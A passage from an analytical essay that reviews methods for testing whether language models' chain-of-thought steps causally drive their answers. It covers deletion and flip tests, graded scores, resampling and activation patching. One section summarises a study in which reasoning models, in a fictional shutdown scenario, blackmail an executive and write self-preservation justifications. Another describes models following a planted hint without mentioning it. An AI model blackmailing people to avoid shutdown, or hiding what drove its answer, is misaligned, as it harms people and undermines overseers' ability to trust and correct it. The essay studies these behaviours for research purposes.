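*S* is meant to make different models comparable, but it is the same in every term and cancels out, so the score is the percentage by which the margin falls. At 100% the correct answer and its rival are tied, and above 100% the answer flips.

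This percentage depends on how much other support the answer has. Suppose each step adds 6 to the correct answer's logit and the strongest rival has a logit of 2. Deleting one of two steps reduces the margin from 10 to 4, or 60%. Deleting one of three reduces it from 16 to 10, or 37.5%, although the deleted step contributed 6 in both cases.

Deleting the later text also changes how redundancy affects the score. Lanham and colleagues noted that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning. Leaving that statement in place could hide the influence of everything before it. Deletion removes the statement, along with any later step that backs up the corrupted one. But earlier steps that back it up remain, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean the earlier steps were already sufficient.

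A high score is also ambiguous, because deleting the rest of the chain could lower the margin even if the step were unchanged. Cutting the chain off after the unchanged step would show how much of the drop comes from the deletion alone.

The chairs example shows how much the order matters. Suppose the two steps contribute equally, but their combined effect is capped at the effect of one. Changing the multiplication to 43 and deleting the addition gives a score of 250%. Changing the addition to 43 gives only 100%, because the multiplication is still there. If the model instead uses only the addition, both steps score 250%, even though the multiplication was an unused backup.

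The same problem affects the paper's main finding, a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the chain, after which further steps have little or negative effect. Late steps have more intact text before them, so this test would give them low scores if they repeated earlier work. The evidence for a consistent horizon is also weak, because according to the paper's table of step counts, only three of the nine peaks fall in that range and two are at the last step.

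The score also depends on the choice of edit. Llama-3.1-8B scored close to zero on the bracket task. The example edit changes how deeply a bracket is nested but not which kind it is, and the correct closing bracket depends on the kind that is open. The model could therefore have used the line and still given the same answer.

Results for the logic puzzles ranged from 84.3% for DeepSeek-Coder to 20.6% for Llama and −52.5% for Gemma-2-9B, which solved 99% of the puzzles. (The paper's main text swaps the first two scores, but both of its tables give them in this order.) Ye and colleagues think Gemma's reasoning distracted it from an answer it already had. Deleting the later steps may have removed the distraction. A corrupted step may also support the right answer by accident. For example, "no wumpus is a zumpus" would help a model conclude that Sam, a zumpus, is not a wumpus.

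### A flawed argument and a change of stance

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) uses a yes-or-no criterion but applies it to the reasoning as well as the answer. It places a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue. A judge model then classifies each part of the output by the answer it supports.

The flawed argument counts as having causal influence if the new reasoning or answer takes a different stance from the original. To be faithful, the model must also be consistent, and it may reject the flawed argument only if it says what is wrong with it. Twelve open models failed on 49.7% of the cases across seven tasks, mostly because they were inconsistent and less often because the argument had no influence.

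One kind of inconsistency is a silent correction, in which the model returns to its original answer without mentioning the flaw. This is good evidence that the model can reach the answer another way. But a model that openly corrects the flaw also fails the test. Its reasoning and answer both end up where they would have been without the argument, so by definition the argument had no causal influence.

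Recovery may explain part of the difference between tasks. Models were faithful in 24.2% of coding cases and 28.1% of mathematical ones, compared with 70.2% of legal ones. Han and colleagues suggest that coding and maths problems force a model to fix any error before it can finish, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments. A low score in mathematics may therefore partly reflect how well models check their work.

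Checking the reasoning as well as the answer reveals some influence that an ordinary flip test would miss. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small, the flawed argument relatively often changed the stance of the reasoning but not the answer.

### Removing one sentence at a time

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* deletes one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and measures how often the answer changes, which it calls necessity. It also presents each sentence on its own and measures how often the model still gives the original answer, which it calls sufficiency. When GPT-5.4 judged film reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% and sufficiency was 98.2%.

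The paper calls such reasoning decorative. But both tests keep the film review in the prompt, so a model that can judge the review directly would get similar scores however much its reasoning contributed to the answer.

The highest scores are questionable for a different reason. Deleting one sentence changed o4-mini's answer on film reviews 88.3% of the time, and a single sentence recovered it only 1.6% of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would recover the original about half the time, so many of the replies probably contained no answer that the software could read. The paper had already found an error of this kind for Claude Opus on a news-sorting task, where correcting the program reduced measured necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

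Two DeepSeek models appear in both papers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports that 91.3% of steps in school arithmetic were necessary, while *RFEval* rates the model faithful in 32.6% of mathematical cases. The corresponding figures for the 70-billion-parameter model are 92.5% and 31.3%. Both results could be correct, because the models might recover from a change to the reasoning when they can keep reasoning but not when they have to answer immediately. Either way, calling these models faithful or unfaithful means little without naming the test used.

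### Does the redundancy bound work?

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* concedes that a model with several redundant routes to an answer would look decorative even if it used them. It then argues that this can't explain the lowest scores. Suppose a model has *k* independent routes, each enough to produce the answer. Deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/*k* of them, so the paper infers that

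$$\text{necessity}\le\frac{1}{k},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad k\le\frac{1}{\text{necessity}}$$

GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% is supposed to imply at least 1,000 routes for judging one film review, which would be absurd.

The inequality implies the opposite. It says that there are *at most* 1,000 routes, and two would satisfy it perfectly well.

The premise is also mistaken, because it treats the share of routes that an edit disrupts as the chance that the answer changes. With two sufficient routes, as in the chairs example, necessity is zero, so the bound gives no reason to rule out redundancy.

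MiniMax-M2.5's necessity of 37% more likely reflects steps that had no backup than the existence of about three routes, which the paper infers by the same reasoning. Three sufficient routes would also give a necessity of zero.

Comparing accuracy with and without reasoning is more informative. On film reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well without reasoning as with it, so it didn't need the written steps. On school arithmetic, reasoning raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. The paper calls this scaffolding and concludes that the structure of the reasoning helps but its content does not. Redundancy explains the result at least as well, because the model may need some of the working without depending on any single line.

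### Scoring the same edits both ways

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. It edited the chain of thought in four ways: cutting it to its first third, replacing it with dots, swapping one word for its opposite, and paraphrasing most of it. It scored each edit in three ways: by the drop in the answer's probability, by the drop in its log-probability, and by whether the answer flipped.

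The measures mostly agreed. For every kind of edit, the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.67, and the two continuous measures ranked the answers almost identically. But at 0.67, one measure accounts for only about 45% of the variation in another. The choice of measure could also affect a conclusion. Models generally relied more on their reasoning in low-resource languages, which have less training text, when questions tested knowledge. This trend was weaker or absent for questions that required reasoning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the two kinds of question was small when measured by log-probability and vanished when the researchers counted flips.

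These correlations don't show how many answers shifted in probability without flipping, but other results in the paper set an upper limit. On English knowledge questions, swapping one word shifted the probability of only 4% of answers by the paper's criterion, so at most 4% can have shifted without flipping. In Yoruba the figure was 35%, so a graded score could add more information there.

Resck and colleagues suggest that models rely more on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. In English, then, models can often recall the answer even when a reasoning step is edited. A model might also keep its answer because the reasoning repeats it elsewhere, but that would presumably happen in Yoruba too, so it wouldn't explain the difference between the languages.

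They also found that models working in lower-resource languages relied on their reasoning for more answers, rather than more heavily for each answer. The average graded score therefore rose mainly because the edits shifted the probability of more answers. In this experiment, the score behaved much like a count of affected answers, even though the measurement was continuous.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested which kind of score better identifies faithful explanations. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs that led to the same answer. For example, one copy believed that Rihanna was a researcher and the other that she was a lawyer, so both answered that she was not a singer. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the copy's belief.

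Continuous scores were better than yes-or-no scores at ranking faithful explanations higher, but all the tests often failed to beat a random baseline. Part of the advantage may come from ties, which are common with yes-or-no scores and don't count as successes. The result supports using continuous scores, but it doesn't show that they can detect redundant steps.

*CASE* (2026), a method for training models to reason more faithfully, still evaluates its results by whether answers flip. In one of its tests, the reasoning is kept fixed while the question is changed, and fewer changed answers are taken as a sign of greater faithfulness. This test can detect whether the question influences the answer directly, without going through the reasoning. Edits to the reasoning leave that direct influence in place.

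### Training a model to score higher

A low score may come from a backup, so training a model to score higher could remove the backup. *LIFT* trains on edited chains with scores between 0.5 and 8. It discards chains below 0.5 because the model has usually ignored the edit or corrected itself, and chains above 8 because they are usually incoherent. *LIFT* also makes the Qwen models' continuations more random so that they are less likely to recover the original answer.

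Suppose an edit changes the product in the chairs example to 48. The chain is likely to be suitable for training if the model then answers 48, and likely to be discarded if the model does the addition and returns to 42. The selection therefore favours following a mistake over checking it, although *LIFT* adds the correct answer to some chains to protect accuracy.

Trained without this protection, Qwen3-8B had an average score of 3.14 on school arithmetic but an accuracy of only 39.2%. With the usual weight on correct answers, its score was 1.33 and its accuracy 86.7%. Training on chains that go wrong could damage a model's arithmetic in several ways, including by removing its ability to recover. *LIFT* reports no significant loss of accuracy at the usual setting, but its figures show Mistral-7B falling from 50% to 41% on the same problems.

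After training, Qwen3-4B wrote three steps for the funeral question, each with a score of about 3, so replacing any one of them with an irrelevant fact would reduce the probability of the correct answer to about 5% or less. The question still contains all the information the model needs, but the model no longer seems able to use it to make up for a replaced step.

Training a model to depend on its written reasoning makes that reasoning more causally faithful if the model had been answering straight from the question. If the model was already using the text and the question was only a backup, the training removes the backup without changing what produced the answer.

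*LIFT*'s truncation scores also rose, from 3.47 to 4.66 for Qwen3-8B on school arithmetic. If scores rose when the whole chain was removed, that would show that the model had come to depend more on its reasoning overall. But the reported scores are averages that also include later cuts, where scores could rise just because the earlier steps are no longer enough.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes a more direct training reward. The model is rewarded if deleting a random step changes its answer and penalized if the answer stays the same. A model that solves the chairs problem in two ways would be penalized for having a working check. It could earn more reward by leaving out the addition or by becoming unable to answer from an incomplete chain.

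In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 200 problems, this method had an average reward of −0.141, compared with −0.343 for a method that rewarded only correct answers. The two methods optimized different rewards, so these averages may not be comparable. According to the paper, the necessity of individual steps after training still needs to be measured.

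## Experiments that also disable the backup

If a backup step can hide the effect of editing another step, a researcher can weaken the backup and repeat the test. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* used an extreme version of this method. Single-step edits had shown almost no effect, so its main tests remove all but a few chosen steps and check whether the model can still answer.

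Steps can matter together even when few of them matter alone. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found that more than 90% of steps were individually dispensable. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* found that the smallest part of a chain that still supported the answer made up 42% of the chain on easy problems and 66% on hard ones. The papers used different models and problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the pattern we would expect if steps back each other up, so that a model can lose almost any one step but still needs a large share of them.

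### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, turned this idea into a score for each sentence of a chain of thought, which they call the True-Thinking Score. To find out what the model would answer at a given point, they cut the text off there and add the words "The final result is". They call everything the model wrote before a step its context. They then measure the probability of the model's original answer with the context intact or altered and with the step intact or altered, which makes four measurements. If *P* stands for that probability, with the state of the context written first and the state of the step second, then

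$$\text{necessity}=P(\text{intact},\text{intact})-P(\text{intact},\text{altered})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=P(\text{altered},\text{intact})-P(\text{altered},\text{altered})$$

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12\big(|\text{necessity}|+|\text{sufficiency}|\big)$$

The necessity effect is measured by an ordinary test of one step. The sufficiency effect is measured by repeating that test with the earlier steps weakened, which can reveal the influence of a step that they were backing up. Zhao and colleagues ignore whether each effect is positive or negative, because a mistaken step can lower the probability of the answer, and a model that follows a mistake is still using the step.

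In the chairs example, suppose the edit is a deletion and the multiplication and addition follow the capped rule, under which two steps support an answer no more strongly than one. Deleting the addition while the multiplication remains changes nothing, so the addition's necessity effect is 0. With the multiplication deleted, the addition raises the probability of 42 from 0.1065 to 0.9796, so its sufficiency effect is 0.873. Its score is 0.437, which is also its Shapley value. The score and the Shapley value always agree when the context is a single step and the edit is a deletion, because both average a step's effect with the other step present and its effect with that step absent.

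The multiplication scores 0.873, twice as much as the later step, even though the two steps are interchangeable. Only earlier text counts as context, and nothing comes before the multiplication, so both of its effects are 0.873. The scores add up to 1.31, more than the 0.873 the two steps contribute together, so they are not shares of the credit. A comparison between an early step and a late one also partly reflects their order.

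### Changing the numbers

Zhao and colleagues usually raise or lower the numbers in a step by 1, 2 or 3, which leaves its length and wording almost the same. They delete a step only if it contains no numbers, and in the context they change only numbers.

This makes a large difference to the chairs example. The table gives the scores when the edit deletes a step and when it changes 42 to 43. It also includes two more rules in which one step overrides the other, so the overridden step matters only if the other is missing.

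| How the model combines the steps | Step | Score, deletion | Score, 42 changed to 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both, with a cap | Multiplication | 0.873 | 0.977 |
| Uses both, with a cap | Addition | 0.437 | 0.489 |
| Later step overrides | Multiplication | 0.873 | 0.977 |
| Later step overrides | Addition | 0.437 | 0.977 |
| Earlier step overrides | Multiplication | 0.873 | 0.977 |
| Earlier step overrides | Addition | 0.437 | 0 |

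With deletion, the addition scores 0.437 whether it was a joint cause, the only cause or an unused backup. Changing the numbers distinguishes the three cases. For example, when the earlier step overrides, the model answers 43 whenever the multiplication gives 43, regardless of the addition's result, so the addition has no effect in either context.

Zhao and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate a decorative step, their term for a step with very little effect. A model checks its work correctly, but after the researchers alter the numbers in the earlier text, it gives a wrong answer despite the check. This is good evidence that the check wasn't supporting the answer much. Deleting the earlier work would have shown whether the check could supply the answer without it.

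The multiplication scores 0.977 under every rule, even when the model's final answer comes entirely from the addition. The test measures the multiplication's effect immediately after that step, before the addition overrides it, so the score shows what the multiplication would have done if the model had answered at that point. The same problem arises in late preemption, where a backup that would have produced the effect looks like a cause if we examine it before the real cause has acted.

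### What the scores show

The 2026 revision of the paper covers eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME. The revision also includes a test on everyday multiple-choice questions. Few of these contain numbers, so GPT-5 wrote the altered steps.

Most scores were very low. On MATH, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of those from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those from Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, steps from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored about 0.03 on average. Only 6.4% of them scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work.

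These figures are better evidence of unused text than the results of single-step deletions, because a step that only repeated an earlier one would usually show a sufficiency effect. But the score is a difference between probabilities, so it saturates near 0 and 1. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the probability of cot *x* by 6.4 × 10⁻¹² with the context intact and by 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ with the context altered. The probability could have been so close to 1 both times that altering the check could barely change it, because the model still had strong support for cot *x* from the question or from its own calculations. Log-odds would show whether that support had weakened.

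The score can also be too low when the probability of the correct answer is near zero with or without the step being tested. For example, a model usually can't solve a competition problem if it has to answer after the third sentence of a long solution, so even an essential sentence at that point scores close to zero. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher scores, on average, in later steps. By contrast, *How Much Thinking is Enough?* found more redundancy in later steps, with 90–98% of steps redundant in the last tenth of the chain and 30–50% in the first. Both findings could be right, because a late step may repeat an answer the model has already reached, but it can also lead the model to that answer largely on its own when the earlier numbers are wrong.

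The pruning test is more convincing than the scores alone because it removes many steps at once. Zhao and colleagues took Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems, removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and gave the model the rest. Its accuracy stayed close to the original level, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. If the low-scoring steps had been backing each other up, removing them together should have reduced accuracy more. They could still have been backups for the steps that remained.

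The researchers also trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 pruned solutions. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its solutions fell by a third, from 732 tokens (short pieces of text) to 488. The paper reports a reduction of 66%, but that is roughly the proportion that remained.

Another experiment supports measuring sufficiency as well as necessity. Zhao and colleagues averaged the network's internal values over steps that scored at least 0.9 and subtracted the average over steps that scored 0. They added the difference to the internal values of an altered step that the model had ignored, to see if the model would now follow it. For the Qwen model on AMC problems, this turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 55.0% of cases, compared with 4.0% for a random change of the same size and 1.5% for a difference based only on deleting single steps. On MATH, using the necessity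 effect alone instead of the full score reduced the success rate from 38.0% to 10.0%.

So the sufficiency effect seems to identify steps that the network processes differently. The advantage was smaller for a Llama model on AMC, at 17.6% against 10.5% for deletion, and increasing attention to the step worked better there. The steps used to find the difference are also extreme cases. Many of the highest-scoring ones may state the answer outright, so the difference could partly reflect the type of sentence.

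### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

The True-Thinking Score weakens only the steps before the one it tests. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* deals with backups that come afterwards. Its aim is practical, since it wants to shorten chains of thought without losing accuracy. It adapts three quantities from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting a chain in place would have produced the correct answer, in cases where the model answered wrongly without it.
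- The probability of necessity is the chance that corrupting a step would have led to a wrong answer, in cases where the original chain led to the correct one.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that the original chain produces the correct answer and the altered chain does not.

Let *S* be the original chain and *S*′ the chain with one step replaced and the later steps rewritten. If *y* is the correct answer, and *A* with a subscript is the answer a chain would lead to, then

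$$\text{PNS}=P(A_S=y,\;A_{S'}\neq y)$$

Nobody can observe this directly, because it concerns what the same model would have done in two different situations. But if the original chain always leads to the correct answer, the first condition is certain and

$$\text{PNS}=1-P(A_{S'}=y)$$

To estimate the remaining probability, the method replaces the step and has a model continue from there several times. The new text must differ in meaning from the original step and from everything that followed it. Another model judges each continuation, and the estimated PNS is 1 minus the average verdict. The method drops steps whose estimate is below a threshold.

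Zhao and colleagues regard this as a version of their necessity effect, because the earlier steps stay as they were. Backups written before the step do stay intact, but the ban on repeating the original text also disables those written after it. In the chairs example, a model that loses the multiplication can't fall back on the same addition. If it now failed to reach 42, that would be strong evidence that it needed one of the two steps.

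The model would probably still get 42, though, by counting two rows at a time (14 + 14 + 14). The multiplication would then have a PNS near zero because of a calculation that was not in the original chain. This result is sensible if the aim is to shorten the text, since the model can do without that step. As a test of what caused the answer, PNS is stricter than the flip test, because a step now has to be better than every alternative the model can produce.

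The results fit this interpretation. For Qwen-2.5-72B on school arithmetic, where alternatives are easy to find, the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0. On AIME problems, it cut the average only from 12.5 to 12.3. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 90% to 97%, but the gain is hard to interpret because the procedure uses the correct answer to decide which chains to prune.

The estimate can also be wrong because the simpler formula requires a chain that always produces the correct answer, and the algorithm checks only whether it did so once. Suppose the original and altered chains are each right 80% of the time. The formula gives the step a PNS of 0.2. But if corrupting a step never turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is another assumption the paper discusses, the true value is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The judging model also assesses whether the continuation is coherent,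 so a clumsy continuation could make the missing step look necessary.

### Resampling from one sentence

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) also lets the model continue after a change, but compares whole distributions of answers. The study used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and ten difficult MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Each problem had one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences.

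They generated 100 continuations from just before each sentence, so that the model wrote something in its place, and 100 from just after it. They measured the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*(*a*) is the proportion of runs that end in answer *a* when the sentence is present, and *p*′(*a*) the proportion when the model replaces it, then

$$D=\sum_a p'(a)\ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Suppose the model answers 42 in 90% of runs with a sentence and in 60% without it, and otherwise answers 48. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The model often replaces a sentence with a close paraphrase, which is weak evidence of whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the replacements whose meaning is relatively different, as measured by a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. They call the resulting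 measure counterfactual importance.

This avoids the problem of asking for an answer too early. In one example, the model has to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It starts towards 20, which wrongly includes a leading zero. Its thirteenth sentence proposes converting the number to decimal first, after which the chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply. The rise doesn't appear if the model has to answer immediately after that sentence, because it hasn't done the conversion yet. The True-Thinking Score is also based on immediate answers, so it would probably miss the sentence too.

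The choice of method changes which sentences seem to matter. Calculations had the largest effects when Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately. When they let it continue, sentences that made plans or expressed doubts had larger effects than calculations. This makes sense if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow, because the model can then redo a lost calculation.

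*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) gives another reason to distrust immediate answers. It compared cutting the text just before a sudden jump in the answer's probability with cutting it just after, on 73 examples where both were possible. It concluded that the text before the jump was already enough for the model to work out the same answer again. A step can therefore greatly change the answer the model would give immediately while barely affecting its final answer.

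But letting the model continue also lets it restore what the researchers removed. If they remove the multiplication in the chairs example, the model might write "There are six rows" and then multiply in the next sentence. The answers would be the same, and the multiplication would have no importance. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with independent sufficient causes or with error correction. (In an appendix they also use "overdetermination" for something else, a context that makes the model write nearly the same sentence every time.)

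### Sentences that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a removed sentence from returning. They used a fictional scenario in which a model called Alex works for a company and learns from its emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him.

The researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. They generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

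To measure a sentence's resilience, the researchers remove it and let the model continue. If a sentence with a similar meaning appears later, they remove that one too and let the model continue from there. Resilience is the number of times the original sentence's content reappears before it stays away. Their counterfactual++ importance is the same divergence as before, but the runs without the sentence include only those in which nothing similar reappears.

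When sentences could reappear, all types had roughly equal importance, so there was no basis for saying which ones led to blackmail. Blocking reappearance produced clear differences. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, were more important than the others. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points.

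Macar and colleagues suggest that the models wrote the statements about survival to justify a decision that had other causes. They call this a null result and note that a model's internal states may not match its text. Still, the experiment is a good example of a measurement that became informative only after the researchers dealt with redundancy.

The high importance of plans is less certain, because keeping only the runs without a plan may also select for runs that would not have ended in blackmail anyway. Suppose the model commits blackmail in 60 of 100 runs whether or not the researchers remove the sentence with the plan. After the removal, the model writes the plan again in exactly the 60 runs that end in blackmail. Keeping only the other 40 leaves no blackmail, and the plan gets an importance of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. It would get the same score if the model had already decided on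 blackmail and wrote the plan only as a consequence.

Resampling at each point where the plan returns reduces the selection effect, because a run that was heading towards blackmail has to continue with a different sentence. If the model still blackmails Kyle, it did not need to write the plan. But the final calculation uses only runs in which the plan no longer appears, so some of the effect may remain.

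A more basic limitation is that the method blocks sentences with similar meanings, but a backup can have a different meaning and still lead to the same answer. In the chairs example, a program that compares sentences might not treat 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 = 42 as a repetition of 6 × 7 = 42. The method would then remove every trace of the multiplication but leave the addition, so the multiplication would have no importance even by the improved measure. A looser standard of similarity would block the addition, but it might also block any sentence that contains the number 42, including the answer.

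### Hand-written and resampled edits

The result of disabling a backup also depends on what the researchers put in its place. Macar and colleagues tested this by adding sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Some were written by hand, and others came from other models or from the same model in a different context. They compared these with sentences the model itself produced at the same point, generating many candidates and keeping those with the intended meaning.

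Hand-written and borrowed sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and when the researchers chose the positions at random.

The immediate effects on the text were less different. These are the proportions of edits after which the model carried on as before and after which it changed its plan:

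| Scenario | Edit | Carried on as before | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Hand-written | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| MATH problems | Hand-written | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| MATH problems | Resampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones did but had much less effect on the outcome. The model may have briefly changed its plan and then returned to blackmail, and this kind of recovery makes single edits hard to interpret.

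The mathematics results were the reverse, with hand-written sentences changing the plan more often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. Their findings are therefore a better reason to doubt small effects in tasks where the model has to make a decision than in mathematics. They do not show that hand-written edits generally understate the influence of mathematical reasoning.

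A language model's next words depend only on the text so far, apart from the randomness in choosing them. It would continue in the same way if a person had typed the identical sentence. Resampled sentences must therefore work better because of their wording, not because the model "meant" them, and they probably fit the situation better. One of them, "However, that's speculative", follows an idea about getting hold of Kyle's passcode, and the model goes on to propose a different plan.

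Lewis faced a similar choice when he limited influence to alterations that are "not too distant" from what happened. Resampling gives researchers a principled way to set that limit, because it uses only alternatives that the model might have written. But they can't use it to study a change the model would never make. For example, if a model always gets 6 × 7 right, resampling won't produce a sentence that gives the answer as 43.

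### Influence spread over many sentences

Blocking one idea at a time works best when the influence lies in one idea, and Macar and colleagues also studied a case where it does not. They gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model exam questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint increased how often the model gave that answer by more than ten percentage points. For each question, they selected a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it.

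They copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue it 100 times, then repeated this with one more sentence of the chain each time. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as the copied text grew longer, without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait", a common sign that it is reconsidering, 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

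Each sentence here may have a small influence, and together they may lead the model to the wrong answer, even if none is a backup for another. A flip test would probably miss all of these influences, and a graded score would give each a small value that is hard to distinguish from noise. Copying longer and longer parts of the chain detects their combined effect because it edits the sentences jointly, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

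### Backups that never appear in the text

All these methods leave the question in place, which gives the model a possible backup route to the answer. If a model can multiply six by seven without writing anything down, a written step may have almost no necessity or sufficiency effect even if the model read its answer from that step. Resampling has the same problem, since the model can do the calculation internally and write 42 without showing any working.

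Detecting this kind of backup requires access to the network. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identified internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a chain of thought. Disabling these shared features greatly reduced the answer's probability in both cases. With a chain of thought, disabling them had almost the same effect as disabling every active feature, so the features active only with written reasoning seemed to add nothing.

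This suggests that a model may use much of the same machinery whether or not it writes its reasoning down. It doesn't show that the text has no effect on the answer, because the shared features could be reading 42 from the text when it is present and calculating it from the question when it isn't. The comparison could also miss a contribution from the remaining features. If disabling the shared features already brings the answer's probability close to zero, disabling the others can hardly lower it further, even if they would have supported the answer on their own. To rule this out, the researchers would need to disable the remaining features first and measure the result in log-odds, then restore them while the shared features are still disabled.

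## Experiments that substitute a value and check for the predicted answer

Deleting a step can't reveal its influence if the model can reach the same answer another way. Researchers can instead write a different value into the step, predict what the answer should be if the model uses that value, and check whether the model gives that answer.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a short program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given the input 3, the model writes out the calculation, including the line y = 4, and answers 8. The researchers then change the line to y = 7 and ask for the answer again. A model that works from the line should now answer 14. If it still answers 8, its answer matches the old value. If it answers 11, the edit has changed the answer, but not to the one the new value predicts.

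In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) changed values in the working of a small model they had trained on long multiplication, then checked whether its answer matched the one their simulation predicted. In one example, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in the working for 8493 × 7, and the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as predicted. Most failed predictions came from shortcuts. When they changed a carried digit in the working for 7967 × 1000, the model still wrote the correct product, apparently by copying 7967 from the question.

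### The load-bearing-steps study

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, make the substitution inside the network. Their problems consist of chains of lookups among made-up names, which the model can't know from its training. Suppose the prompt says that the teacher of Dax is Wug and the teacher of Wug is Fep, and asks for the teacher of Dax's teacher. The model writes Wug as its first step, then Fep, and answers Fep. The prompt also says that the teacher of Lorp is Mib, so if the first step were Lorp, the answer should be Mib. The test has four stages:

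1. Change one fact in the prompt so that the first step becomes Lorp, and let the model write its reasoning.
2. Record the network's internal values, at one layer, at the place where it writes Lorp.
3. Go back to the original prompt and reasoning, and overwrite the values at Wug with the recorded ones. This is called patching.
4. Let the model continue from there.

The model's answer causally depends on the step if the model now answers Mib. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call this criterion flip-to-target. An answer that is neither Fep nor Mib counts only as a disruption.

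They tested two models on problems with two to six lookups, using only problems the model had solved in the required format. They also made the same substitutions in the text, replacing Wug with Lorp and letting the model continue.

| Result | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems used, out of 250 | 224 | 120 |
| Predicted answer after patching | 76.9% | 54.8% |
| Predicted answer after editing the text | 88.2% | 67.6% |
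| After patching, two lookups | 75–79% | 68.4% |
| After patching, six lookups | 75–79% | 29.7% |

The controls suggest that the steps carried specific content. When the researchers patched the same values into a random place outside the steps, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer only about 9–13% of the time. Patching after the model had answered had no effect. When they patched in a name from another problem, one that appeared nowhere in the prompt, the model answered with that name in 1–15% of cases, so it was mostly not repeating whatever name it received.

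In a further control, the researchers patched the original fact in the prompt and had the model write all its reasoning again. This produced the predicted answer 83% of the time, which they treat as the ceiling for patching. The paper says patching a step reaches about 96% of this ceiling, but the 76.9% success rate for patching a step is only 93% of it.

### Does text editing overstate faithfulness?

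Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's main warning is that text editing overstates faithfulness, especially on easy problems. For Qwen3-4B, 111 substitutions produced the predicted answer only as text edits and 14 only as patches, a net difference of 11.4 percentage points. The gap was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on those with six. They suggest that the model may simply be re-reading a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

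This conclusion is doubtful. If faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written text, a faithful model uses the text by re-reading it. Both tests also require the same predicted answer, so the gap can't be due to a looser criterion for text edits.

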